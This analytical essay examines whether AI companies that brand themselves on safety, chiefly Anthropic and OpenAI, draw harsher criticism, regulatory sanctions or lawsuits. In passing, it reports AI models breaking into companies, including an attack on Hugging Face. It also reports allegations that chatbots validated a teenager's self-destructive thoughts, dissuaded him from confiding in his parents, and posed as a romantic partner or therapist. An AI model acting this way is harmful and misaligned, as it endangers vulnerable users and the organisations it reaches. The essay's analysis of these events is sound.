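Critics who accuse a company of hypocrisy usually quote its promise, point to conduct that contradicts it, and infer a motive that explains both. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised and published on November 18, 2026, follows this pattern in three sentences. The signatories cite Anthropic's warning that AI able to improve itself could concentrate power and escape human control. They object that the company "races to build it first", has weakened its safety pledges and has lobbied for "self-serving regulation". They then accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it tries to "amass power".

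*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the center's more detailed case that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The conclusion that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" rebuts a claim to be safe in absolute terms, but Anthropic mainly brands itself as safer than other developers. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute could therefore both sign on to that conclusion without contradicting themselves, even though their institute had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier.

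The conduct is also partly in dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company argued for a stronger version of California's AI safety law SB 53 than the one that passed. That could be true even if Anthropic worked to weaken other bills.

Motive is the hardest part to establish. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) put "safety" in quotation marks when describing Anthropic's branding, which implies that the branding is a pretence. But the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, described the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". A company that has convinced itself of this is deluded, not hypocritical in the strict sense, which requires bad faith. The signatories probably disagree about this. They include Tegmark, who campaigns against catastrophic risk, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement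 to build AI as fast as possible and so is unlikely to have felt betrayed by a broken promise to go slowly.

### Why Anthropic was the target

The preamble to *The MisAnthropic Statement* is the most direct evidence of a hypocrisy penalty among advocates. The signatories acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but say they single out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation for commercial and political gain. Thomas Wolf signed even though OpenAI's models, not Anthropic's, had attacked his company, Hugging Face, in July.

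The signatories' second reason was that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which OpenAI had not yet done. If the same people publish a similar statement when OpenAI lists its shares, the timing will look more important than the branding.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and another signatory, made a more careful version of the argument a day later. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), posted as So8res, he judged Anthropic by its leaders' beliefs more than by any particular pledge. They think superintelligent machines might well destroy humanity, and they justify building them by saying that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others. Soares wrote that he wasn't confident whether this is moral. But he argued that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to do everything possible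 to "change the circumstances", meaning the race itself.

This argument is harder to answer than a complaint about a broken pledge, because a company can rewrite a policy but can't easily disown the reason it was founded. Even if Anthropic were more careful than all its rivals, it could still fail Soares's test if it did too little to slow the race for everyone.

Soares did accuse the company of something closer to bad faith in its public relations, which he called "slimy". His example was a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". Amodei had elsewhere put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25 percent. A listener who knew both remarks could reasonably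 suspect him of tailoring his message to his audience, although some people would describe one chance in four as "not all that high".

### Two resignations

The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, prompted Cooper's question. When he announced on September 8 that he was leaving Anthropic, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

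Under Godfrey's account of blame, the charge against Anthropic is the more serious one, because knowing about a harm is part of having a guilty mind. Two of Coxon's colleagues then gave more evidence of that knowledge. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

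Journalists did not agree on whether this amounted to hypocrisy. In *‘Gambling with our lives’*, an Associated Press story, Huamani (2026) reported the accusation alongside Anthropic's long-standing pitch as the more responsible company and its recent promise to "prioritize safety over speed", but left readers to judge the motive. The AP's story on the break-ins had introduced Anthropic only as a San Francisco company, so reporters may be more likely to mention a promise when someone accuses the firm of breaking it.

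*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) called the situation "not hypocrisy but a trap". Stanciuc argued that everyone involved seems to believe in the danger, but no company thinks it can stop alone, because the least worried competitor would take the lead. She also pointed out that Coxon had never called the safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure it was under. At the other extreme, *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, by the British columnist d'Ancona (2026), ran under a standfirst that contrasted the company's "pious claims" about averting an apocalypse with its trillion-dollar share offering.

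David Robinson made a different sort of accusation when he left OpenAI less than a month later. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and explained his decision in an essay for The Atlantic. In passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, which it calls "iterative deployment". The company looks for problems after release and improves its safeguards in response. Robinson thought that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He wanted the kind of rigour expected of nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

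Robinson argued that OpenAI had followed its openly stated approach of iterative deployment, but that this approach was no longer careful enough. This is a charge of carelessness, and making it doesn't require judging whether OpenAI meant its promises.

Coxon's posts got far more attention than earlier resignations. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as for the departure of Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. That ratio doesn't measure the size of a hypocrisy penalty, because Coxon accused OpenAI in the same posts, his colleagues publicly agreed with him, and AI models had been breaking into companies all summer.

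Novelty may have helped too. Nolan noted that Anthropic had "largely avoided these rebukes" in the past, while OpenAI attracted most of them. Insiders may have been lenient toward Anthropic earlier. Low turnover could also explain the difference, since people who stay rarely denounce their employer, and Shaya Zarkesh, a former employee, has observed that few people leave Anthropic.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

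In October, someone leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz criticised both the bill and the response from Anthropic's head of federal affairs in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, then listed nine things Anthropic had done and asked, in effect, what kind of company it was. Amodei answered him at length, and Mowshowitz set out both sides in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

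| What Calvin listed | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team; computing deals worth $500 billion; heavy spending on speeding up AI research; Claude leading 26 percent of AI development tasks | This is ordinary business and predates the call to slow the frontier |
| A scaling policy without unilateral commitments to stop; a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
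| A letter telling Congress that the break-ins came from misconfiguration; the remark "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill, which would override much state law | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Amodei also listed choices that he said had helped safety and cost Anthropic money. They included supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, adopting strict safeguards against biological weapons, delaying the release of Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He argued that these "far outweigh" Calvin's examples.

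The two lists are evidence on different questions, so it is hard to see how one could outweigh the other. In terms of the formula, Calvin was trying to show that Anthropic had broken strong promises in the domain where it made them. Amodei was mainly trying to show that the company's motives are sincere, but its sacrifices don't restore a commitment it has dropped. Mowshowitz accepted that the sacrifices were substantial and saw no "nefarious schemes" behind the choices, but thought other legitimate considerations had forced several of them. If so, those choices are weaker evidence of good character than if Anthropic had made them freely.

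Amodei also disputed what Anthropic had promised. He wrote that much of what Calvin criticised followed from a strategy Anthropic had held for many years, a "race to the top" in which it shows rivals how to build AI responsibly. He thinks this works far better if the company is at the frontier, so in his view Anthropic keeps its promise by competing hard.

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) recalls Anthropic's strategy changing over time. At first, the company was unsure whether to do research on more capable models. Then it meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. If Zarkesh is right, Amodei was defending the latest version of the strategy as though it were the original. He need not have been deceitful in doing so. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that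 Amodei cares immensely about the world, and blames motivated reasoning. A company that considers itself the safest has a reason to keep distrusting its competitors, because that distrust justifies moving fast.

### Better than the rest and still not good enough

Mowshowitz called Anthropic "a frustrating company" with a relatively strong but still inadequate safety culture, and wrote that a developer can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thought Anthropic could succeed, though it has some operations to fix, if making AI safe mainly requires competence and concern for the future. If it requires much more than that, he thought the outlook was grim whichever company leads.

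This is the best defence of Anthropic against the charge of hypocrisy, because it explains how the company can deserve severe criticism and still have a good safety record. It also explains why critics who mostly agree on the facts reach such different verdicts. But it doesn't excuse Anthropic for dropping specific commitments, which were promises about its own conduct and didn't depend on how its rivals behaved.

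A second defence is that critics press hardest where they expect someone to listen. Calvin got a long reply from a chief executive who called his comments constructive and conceded some mistakes. Zarkesh wrote to former colleagues hoping to change their minds. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) is a long critique that begins with the case for Anthropic, including that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and ends with advice for the company and its staff. People don't usually write such things to a company they have given up on. Counting critical essays would therefore exaggerate how badly the critics think of Anthropic, and some of what looks like a penalty may arise because the company is approachable.

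The November statement fits this explanation less well. Its signatories addressed the public just before a share sale and asked readers to reject Anthropic's ambitions, which people don't usually do when they want a company to improve.

### Whether weaker claims bring milder criticism

Safety advocates also criticize developers that promise less. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade and dropped it to seventh place from fourth in the previous edition, while moving Meta up from sixth to fourth. Robinson's account of OpenAI was at least as damning as much of what critics wrote about Anthropic.

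The institute's reviewers criticised the whole industry's turn to military work, but only four developers could also be accused of going back on their word. The reviewers described Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having reversed earlier bans on such work. xAI and Mistral, which took much the same position in the end, had already been seeking defence partnerships.

Safety branding seems to add a charge of hypocrisy to the charge of recklessness, since critics use "reckless" for Anthropic as well as for companies with less safety branding. The November statement called Anthropic's attempt to amass power reckless, and Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI together of gambling with lives.

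Some critics think Anthropic's promises covered the wrong dangers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued that Anthropic had always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of harm from current systems. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Critics who hold this view would give Anthropic little credit even if it kept its promises perfectly.

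These critics are also a small, overlapping group. Soares, Tegmark, Aguirre and Hendrycks all signed the same statement, so their criticisms aren't independent evidence of how advocates in general feel.

### What the criticism cost

The November statement had no obvious effect on the share sale. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that more than 1,000 people signed it within a week. They also reported that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the day after the statement came out, in the largest such offering ever. Investors had only a day to reconsider, and few of them probably learned from the statement that Anthropic was building self-improving AI, because the company was advertising it, according to the center.

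Damage to its reputation among staff may matter more to a company that recruits by appealing to people's conscience. Coxon urged other researchers to consider whether to stay quiet or call for different conditions, and Zarkesh left partly over doubts that Anthropic had made the world better. But two departures are little evidence about the rest of the workforce, and nobody has published figures on whether fewer people apply or more turn down offers.

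Some of the political backlash extended to the whole industry. After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Huamani. Such a law would apply to OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as Anthropic, whatever each had promised.

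## How data-protection and consumer regulators treat safety claims

Safety advocates can condemn a developer for any reason, but regulators can penalise it only for breaking a law. The laws that have mattered most for chatbots are data-protection law and consumer law. Under data-protection law, regulators examine whether a company handled personal data lawfully, and a reputation for care is no defence. Under consumer law, a safety promise can itself be illegal if it is deceptive.

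The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, explain what they do with it, build protections into their products and report leaks. When setting a fine, regulators must consider how serious the violation was, whether the company was negligent and what it did to limit the damage. They also consider whether the company followed an officially approved code of conduct, but a developer's own policy doesn't count as one. Under the rules as written, a safety reputation should therefore bring neither leniency nor a hypocrisy penalty in a privacy case.

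### When a safety promise is deceptive

In the United States, section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive commercial practices. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer regulator that enforces it, explained its test for deception in a policy statement (FTC, 1983). A company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The FTC doesn't have to show that anybody was deceived or that the company acted in bad faith, so a company that sincerely believed its own promise can still be liable.

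Suppose a developer's page for parents says, "We test every new model for risks to children before we release it," but the developer skips the tests for one model because a rival is about to launch. The statement is a factual claim, and it is false for that model. Because the page addresses parents, the FTC would consider how a reasonable parent would understand the claim, and most would take it literally. A note elsewhere on the site exempting urgent releases probably wouldn't help, because the FTC recognises that people often don't read the fine print. Materiality would be the easiest element to establish, because the FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material. The developer could be liable even if the model never harmed a child.

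The case is harder if the developer ran every test it said it ran and the chatbot still encouraged a boy to hurt himself, because the developer's claim about testing is then literally true. The FTC would have to argue that parents reasonably read more into the claim, for example that the tests were good enough to catch this kind of failure, and it might need a survey to prove that parents read it that way.

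A slogan such as "safety-first company" is even harder to attack. The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration, known as puffery, and honest opinions whose limits consumers understand. But it once refused to excuse the phrase "electronic miracle" in advertising for a television antenna, because the surrounding claims encouraged people to take it seriously. An opinion can also be deceptive if the company doesn't hold it. In general, though, a specific promise is riskier than a vague one, which is unfortunate because outsiders can check specific promises. Where a claim appears also matters, because a later policy statement, FTC (2016), applies only to commercial speech, and a chief executive's essay about human extinction is much less obviously commercial than a sales page.

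The EU test, in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, is similar. A practice is misleading if it contains false information or its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer, and if either is likely to lead the consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Leaving out important information can also be misleading. The parents' page would probably fail this test too. The test would still apply if the chatbot were free, at least in Italy, where the consumer authority treats the choice to use a free chatbot as a "commercial decision", according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations*.

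The directive also covers companies that break a code of conduct they advertise following, if the commitment was firm and verifiable rather than aspirational. It is unclear whether a policy that one company wrote for itself, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, would qualify as a code.

The FTC has already brought a deception claim over an AI company's safety promises, though not a chatbot developer's. Evolv sells scanners that use AI to detect weapons, and more than 800 American schools had them. The FTC alleged that Evolv had advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, and more accurately than metal detectors. In October 2022, one of the scanners reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which somebody then used to stab a student. When school officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50 percent. The FTC announced no fine. The main sanctions in the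 proposed settlement were that Evolv had to let some schools cancel their contracts and could no longer misrepresent its accuracy or test results.

According to Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*, the FTC has since shifted its attention to false claims about AI products and set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, objecting to banning a product merely because someone might use it for fraud. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three cases over deceptive AI marketing since April 2025. Under this policy, a developer with a risky product and no safety claims might have less to fear from the FTC than one with a safer product and an inaccurate claim. The state suits against OpenAI follow similar reasoning, since they rest partly on its assurances about safety.

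### The ChatGPT case in Italy

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, is among the most active in Europe. On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats and may have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details. Ten days later, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. On April 11 it agreed to suspend the block if OpenAI met nine conditions. By April 28, OpenAI reported that it had dealt with the first seven, which included a clearer privacy notice, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age gate.

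In its ninth condition, the Garante had asked OpenAI for a non-promotional information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, and wanted to agree the content in advance. On May 15, OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers without that agreement, and one of the papers also ran an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer. OpenAI later offered radio and television messages, but the Garante thought these plans were inadequate too.

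The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, and its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) breaks down the total. OpenAI was fined €9 million for failing to show that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began, for giving people too little information and for having no age checks. Another €5.68 million, or 38 percent of the total, was for not running the campaign as the Garante had ordered. The remaining €320,000, or 2 percent, was for not reporting to the Garante the leak that started the case, which may have affected 440 Italians.

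As part of its defence, OpenAI argued that it was a non-profit research company that had never planned a major consumer service and had quickly improved its practices once ChatGPT became popular. The Garante replied that companies must comply before they start using people's data, and treated the delay as negligence. At a hearing, OpenAI had also said that it had followed a privacy model from the beginning, based on transparency, collecting little data and letting users opt out. The Garante took this as proof that OpenAI knew what the law required.

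That is the closest the case comes to a hypocrisy penalty, but the resemblance is weak. OpenAI made the statement in its legal defence, not in its advertising, and the Garante had already given another reason for finding negligence.

The Garante showed OpenAI some leniency, based on what the company did after the block. It gave OpenAI credit for the new privacy notices, the age gates and the limits on personal data in training. It said the size of the fine reflected OpenAI's "cooperative stance", ThePrint reported. OpenAI called its approach to privacy "industry-leading" and complained that the fine was nearly twenty times what it had earned in Italy during the period.

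On March 18, 2026, Rome's civil court annulled the Garante's whole decision, including the fine, on jurisdictional grounds unrelated to how careful OpenAI had been (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where that base is. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on February 15, 2024, 20 days after the Garante had notified OpenAI of the charges. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before that date. The court held that the case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not yet made a final decision when Ireland took over.

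The judge decided the case on the first of OpenAI's ten objections and never considered whether the company had broken the rules on transparency, training data or age checks. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), published the next day, nevertheless described the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision.

### Replika, DeepSeek and other chatbots

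The Garante also opened an inquiry on its own initiative into Replika, a companion chatbot made by the American company Luka. It blocked the app in February 2023, largely over risks to children, and fined Luka €5 million in 2025. Luka had said it excluded minors, but it had no way of checking users' ages at the time of the block. The Garante still considered its age checks inadequate when it set the fine.

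In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what it did with Italians' data. DeepSeek answered that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante blocked DeepSeek two days after asking.

Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, also investigated DeepSeek under consumer law for allegedly doing too little to warn users about hallucinations (false or invented answers). The AGCM alleged a misleading omission rather than a false promise. According to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, its concerns included a generic warning that appeared only in English. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) dates the start of the investigation to June 2025, whereas PPC Land gives April 2. The AGCM closed the case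 in December 2025 after accepting binding commitments, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*.

The AGCM settled similar cases against Mistral and the Turkish operator of Nova AI in the same way. According to the AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*, the commitments would improve information on websites and apps, including before people register or pay. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that the companies had 120 days to comply or risk fines.

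| Product and regulator | Trigger | Speed | Sanction | Developer's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Garante | Leak of users' data, then wider privacy failings | Block in 10 days, fine after 19 months | Block, then €15 million, later annulled | Fixed most problems but mishandled the required campaign |
| Replika, Garante | Regulator's own inquiry into risks to children | Fine about two years after the block | Block, then €5 million | Age checks still inadequate when fined |
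| DeepSeek, Garante | Doubts about its use of Italians' data | Block two days after the first questions | Block | Denied that EU law applied |
| DeepSeek, AGCM | Poor warnings about false answers | Six to nine months | Binding commitments, no fine | Offered commitments |
| Mistral, AGCM | Poor warnings about false answers | Eight months | Binding commitments, no fine | Offered commitments |

These consumer cases suggest that promising less may not keep developers out of legal trouble. Mistral has little safety branding, but that didn't protect it, because consumer law also covers failing to tell people about a product's faults. Developers can therefore get into trouble for not disclosing known risks, though they can safely leave their good practices unmentioned.

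None of these five cases concerns Claude or Gemini. ChatGPT and Claude already carried a short notice that they can make mistakes, which may be why the AGCM began with other chatbots. If so, they were spared because of the notice rather than their reputation. The AGCM also investigated Meta over its AI, but that was a competition case unrelated to Meta's safety record. The AGCM (2025) opened the investigation in July 2025 over possible abuse of market power, and that December it adopted interim measures over terms that kept rival chatbots off WhatsApp.

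### What the differences track

A company's legal presence in Europe explains the most about how regulators handled these cases. It decided the ChatGPT case in court. It also limited what the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, did about Grok in January 2026, when it issued a warning and worked with the Irish authority that oversees X (Reuters' *Italy’s privacy watchdog warns Grok over deepfake AI content* (2026)). DeepSeek had no European base, so the Garante dealt with it directly.

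Cooperation seems to affect the size and length of a sanction more than whether a case begins. OpenAI got ChatGPT back online in Italy within about a month of the block by meeting most of the Garante's demands, and the AGCM fined none of the three companies that offered commitments. DeepSeek's refusal to accept the Garante's authority probably explains why the Garante blocked it so quickly. However, a company that has just been blocked has a strong reason to cooperate, whatever it has said about itself before.

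Children's safety was a concern in the ChatGPT and Replika cases and in the FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots. Market size mattered mainly when the Garante judged how serious OpenAI's violations were. It noted that ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy and that almost anyone's data might have gone into training. But regulators have also brought cases over far smaller products, such as Replika and Nova AI.

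There is little sign that safety reputation mattered. The Garante used the same emergency power against OpenAI, which publicly committed itself to safe AI, as against a companion app and a Chinese newcomer. This is weak evidence because OpenAI may not have had much of a safety reputation in Italy in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. Anthropic would be a better test, but it didn't bring Claude to European consumers until May 2024. By then, the Garante had told the industry what it expected and Anthropic could learn from OpenAI's mistakes, so a clean record for Anthropic in Italy would not prove leniency.

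### Whether goodwill lowers a sanction

The best evidence that goodwill can influence officials comes from foreign bribery cases. *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) studied 131 cases between 1989 and 2016 in which American companies settled with US authorities under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. It compared each sanction with the revenue the company gained from its bribes, and measured goodwill using ratings of the company's conduct towards employees, communities and the environment, among other things.

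They treat each settlement as a bargain, which explains how reputation could matter even to a prosecutor who doesn't care about it. If the guidelines suggest a sanction of Z, the two sides settle on

S = Z × (1 + a − b) ÷ 2

where a is the share of Z that prosecutors expect to collect at trial after legal costs, and b is the share the company expects to avoid. With Z at $20 million, a at 0.6 and b at 0.2, they settle for $14 million. If the company is popular enough with jurors to move both a and b to 0.4, the figure drops to $10 million. Prosecutors may also simply give a well-regarded company the benefit of the doubt.

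In the basic comparison, a company rated one standard deviation more responsible than others in its industry received a sanction about 30 percent lower, a reduction of $6.6 million from an average of $22 million. This could be because responsible companies commit milder offences. To account for that, Hong and colleagues used the length of the legal code in each company's home state, adjusted for population. Companies in states with longer codes had better ratings, but a longer code shouldn't make a foreign subsidiary's bribes any less serious. This method raised the estimated reduction to 65 percent, or $14.3 million.

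The direction of the effect looks fairly reliable, but the estimate of its size doesn't. The headline figure is too high even if the method is sound, because it comes from treating a coefficient of −0.65 on a logarithmic scale as a 65 percent reduction. The exact conversion is 48 percent, or roughly $10.5 million. The method also has weaknesses, since states with longer codes had higher earnings and better-paid judges, and companies there might hire better lawyers. The result held when the researchers controlled for several such differences, but it became less precise. An earlier version, *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015), put the difference at only $2 million.

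The more responsible companies were no more likely to have reported their own bribery, so self-disclosure doesn't explain their lighter sanctions. In Italy, by contrast, the credit OpenAI received was for specific fixes.

The finding probably applies better to American settlements than to European privacy fines. FTC and state cases often end in negotiation, and jurors may matter in some of them, whereas the Garante had to justify each part of its fine in writing and defend it in court. The finding is also harder to apply when a company's good reputation and its alleged misconduct concern the same subject. A company that treats its workers well may get some sympathy over a bribe paid by a distant subsidiary, but a developer accused of lying about safety would be relying on the reputation in dispute.

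### Incidents without an official response

Most AI incidents never reach a settlement. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from the news. Only 48 incidents, or 5 percent, had a report that the database's editors had tagged as a response. The editors defined a response as a public statement from the company that built or used the system, but only 5 of the 163 tagged reports met that definition. The others mostly recorded reactions from victims, parents or lawmakers, or the company's replies to journalists and officials.

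These numbers don't measure how often regulators act, and they probably understate how often companies respond, since the editors began tagging responses only in 2023 and rely heavily on English-language news. Richards and colleagues' comparison of similar incidents is more useful. They found that when a large technology company's own product harmed users, the company engaged seriously if a regulator had jurisdiction and applied pressure, and otherwise said little or nothing. Only seven such incidents had tagged responses, and authorities had held the company to account in three of them, partly under existing trading and data laws.

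Few incidents lead to any official consequence, so reputation might matter most when regulators decide whom to investigate. The companies in the bribery study had an average responsibility score of about −1, compared with 0.1 for companies generally. Perhaps responsible companies pay fewer bribes, or perhaps prosecutors are slower to suspect them. If AI regulators are also slower to suspect developers with a good safety reputation, they would show leniency by not opening investigations, which would leave no fines or published decisions to compare.

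## What the teen-harm lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI show

Families can sue before a regulator acts. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, eleven months before the FTC began asking chatbot companies about children. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. Each suit followed the suicide of a teenage son who had spent months talking to a chatbot.

Character.AI mainly sells entertainment, whereas OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit and promised AI that would benefit humanity. If breaking a safety promise makes legal trouble worse, OpenAI should face more of it than Character.AI for comparable harm. Two lawsuits can't establish whether this happens, and no jury has decided either one.

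| | Garcia v. Character Technologies | Raine v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal court in Florida | State court in California |
| Other defendants | The founders and Google | Sam Altman |
| Main claims | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence, deceptive practices | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition |
| Status | Settled in January 2026 | Still pending in March 2026 |

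### The two cases

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he died in February 2024. ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit* reports that she alleged a chatbot had drawn him into sexualised conversations. According to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026), her lawyers said that Character.AI had few if any ways to protect him or alert an adult, and that the chatbot misleadingly presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and even a psychotherapist.

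In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product insofar as the alleged defects lay in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. Neither decision depended on what Character.AI had promised, so both could help people suing a company whatever its reputation.

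The defendants settled before trial. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that they also settled four other cases. Miller (2026) notes in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* that social media companies facing similar accusations had chosen to fight them.

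Adam Raine died in April 2025 at age 16. His parents say that ChatGPT began as his homework assistant, came to validate his most self-destructive thoughts, and dissuaded him from confiding in them. Courthouse News described their lawsuit as the first known wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. It also reported their claim that the company rushed out GPT-4o, the model Adam used, despite clear safety problems. OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer that November and argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. The case was still ongoing in March 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*.

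Safety branding may not explain why Character.AI, an entertainment company, settled and OpenAI, which brands itself on safety, did not. Google, which also says it builds AI responsibly, was part of the Character.AI settlement. And the Raines' case was only seven months old by March, while Garcia's took fifteen months to settle.

The lawsuits make similar legal claims. The Raines' *Complaint* (2025) lists seven, four of which concern the product's design and missing warnings. The others are wrongful death, a survival action (a claim on behalf of the person who died) and a breach of California's unfair competition law. A company could face all seven even if it had never made public statements about safety.

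A promise of safety could still matter in a design-defect claim. Under one test California courts use, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Telling parents that a chatbot is safe raises that expectation. No court has yet ruled against OpenAI on this basis, but safety branding can count against a developer in this way even if nobody has accused it of lying.

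Character.AI didn't brand itself on safety, but Garcia could still bring a deception claim based on the chatbot's statements about what it was. Her complaint also quoted an interview in which co-founder Noam Shazeer said large companies saw "too much brand risk" in launching anything fun. Plaintiffs can use a founder's impatience with caution to suggest recklessness, much as those suing OpenAI can use its promises to suggest bad faith.

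### What Florida did with OpenAI's words

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged dangers, and also sued Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on OpenAI's safety statements much more openly than the Raines' list of claims does. It opens with material from the company's parental controls page, followed by the words "Not so."

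OpenAI had introduced those controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) reports that on the day of the suit, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve and called it a "top priority" that ChatGPT not make a hard moment worse. Florida later used the new controls against OpenAI, objecting that children's accounts don't have to be linked to a parent's and that linked parents get alerts only in limited situations.

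Florida also quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and cites a social media post assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. The mission statement is about artificial general intelligence and humanity and is only loosely connected to a boy's conversations at home, while the post concerns exactly the harm that Florida alleges. In the combined formula, domain match is therefore low for the mission statement and close to 1 for the post, but Florida presents both as part of a single marketing campaign.

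The quotations matter most in Florida's third legal claim, for deceptive practices. Two of the five deceptions Florida alleges there are about safety. It says OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe, including by calling safety part of its mission, and falsely claimed that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. The other three are overstating what ChatGPT can do, making it falsely appear human and failing to warn of its dangers.

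Of the two safety claims, the one about testing is more specific and looks more dangerous for OpenAI. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before a Google release and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation. Altman allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time. Florida also says the company's Preparedness Framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems. Much of this comes from press interviews with former employees, and OpenAI has not yet answered it at trial. The "core to our mission" claim is harder to disprove because a company can care about safety and still do it badly.

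Florida uses OpenAI's warnings as well as its promises. It quotes Altman's remarks about AI ending the world and a 2023 technical report in which OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 might produce "advice on committing crimes". Florida law allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, and OpenAI's warnings are evidence of that knowledge.

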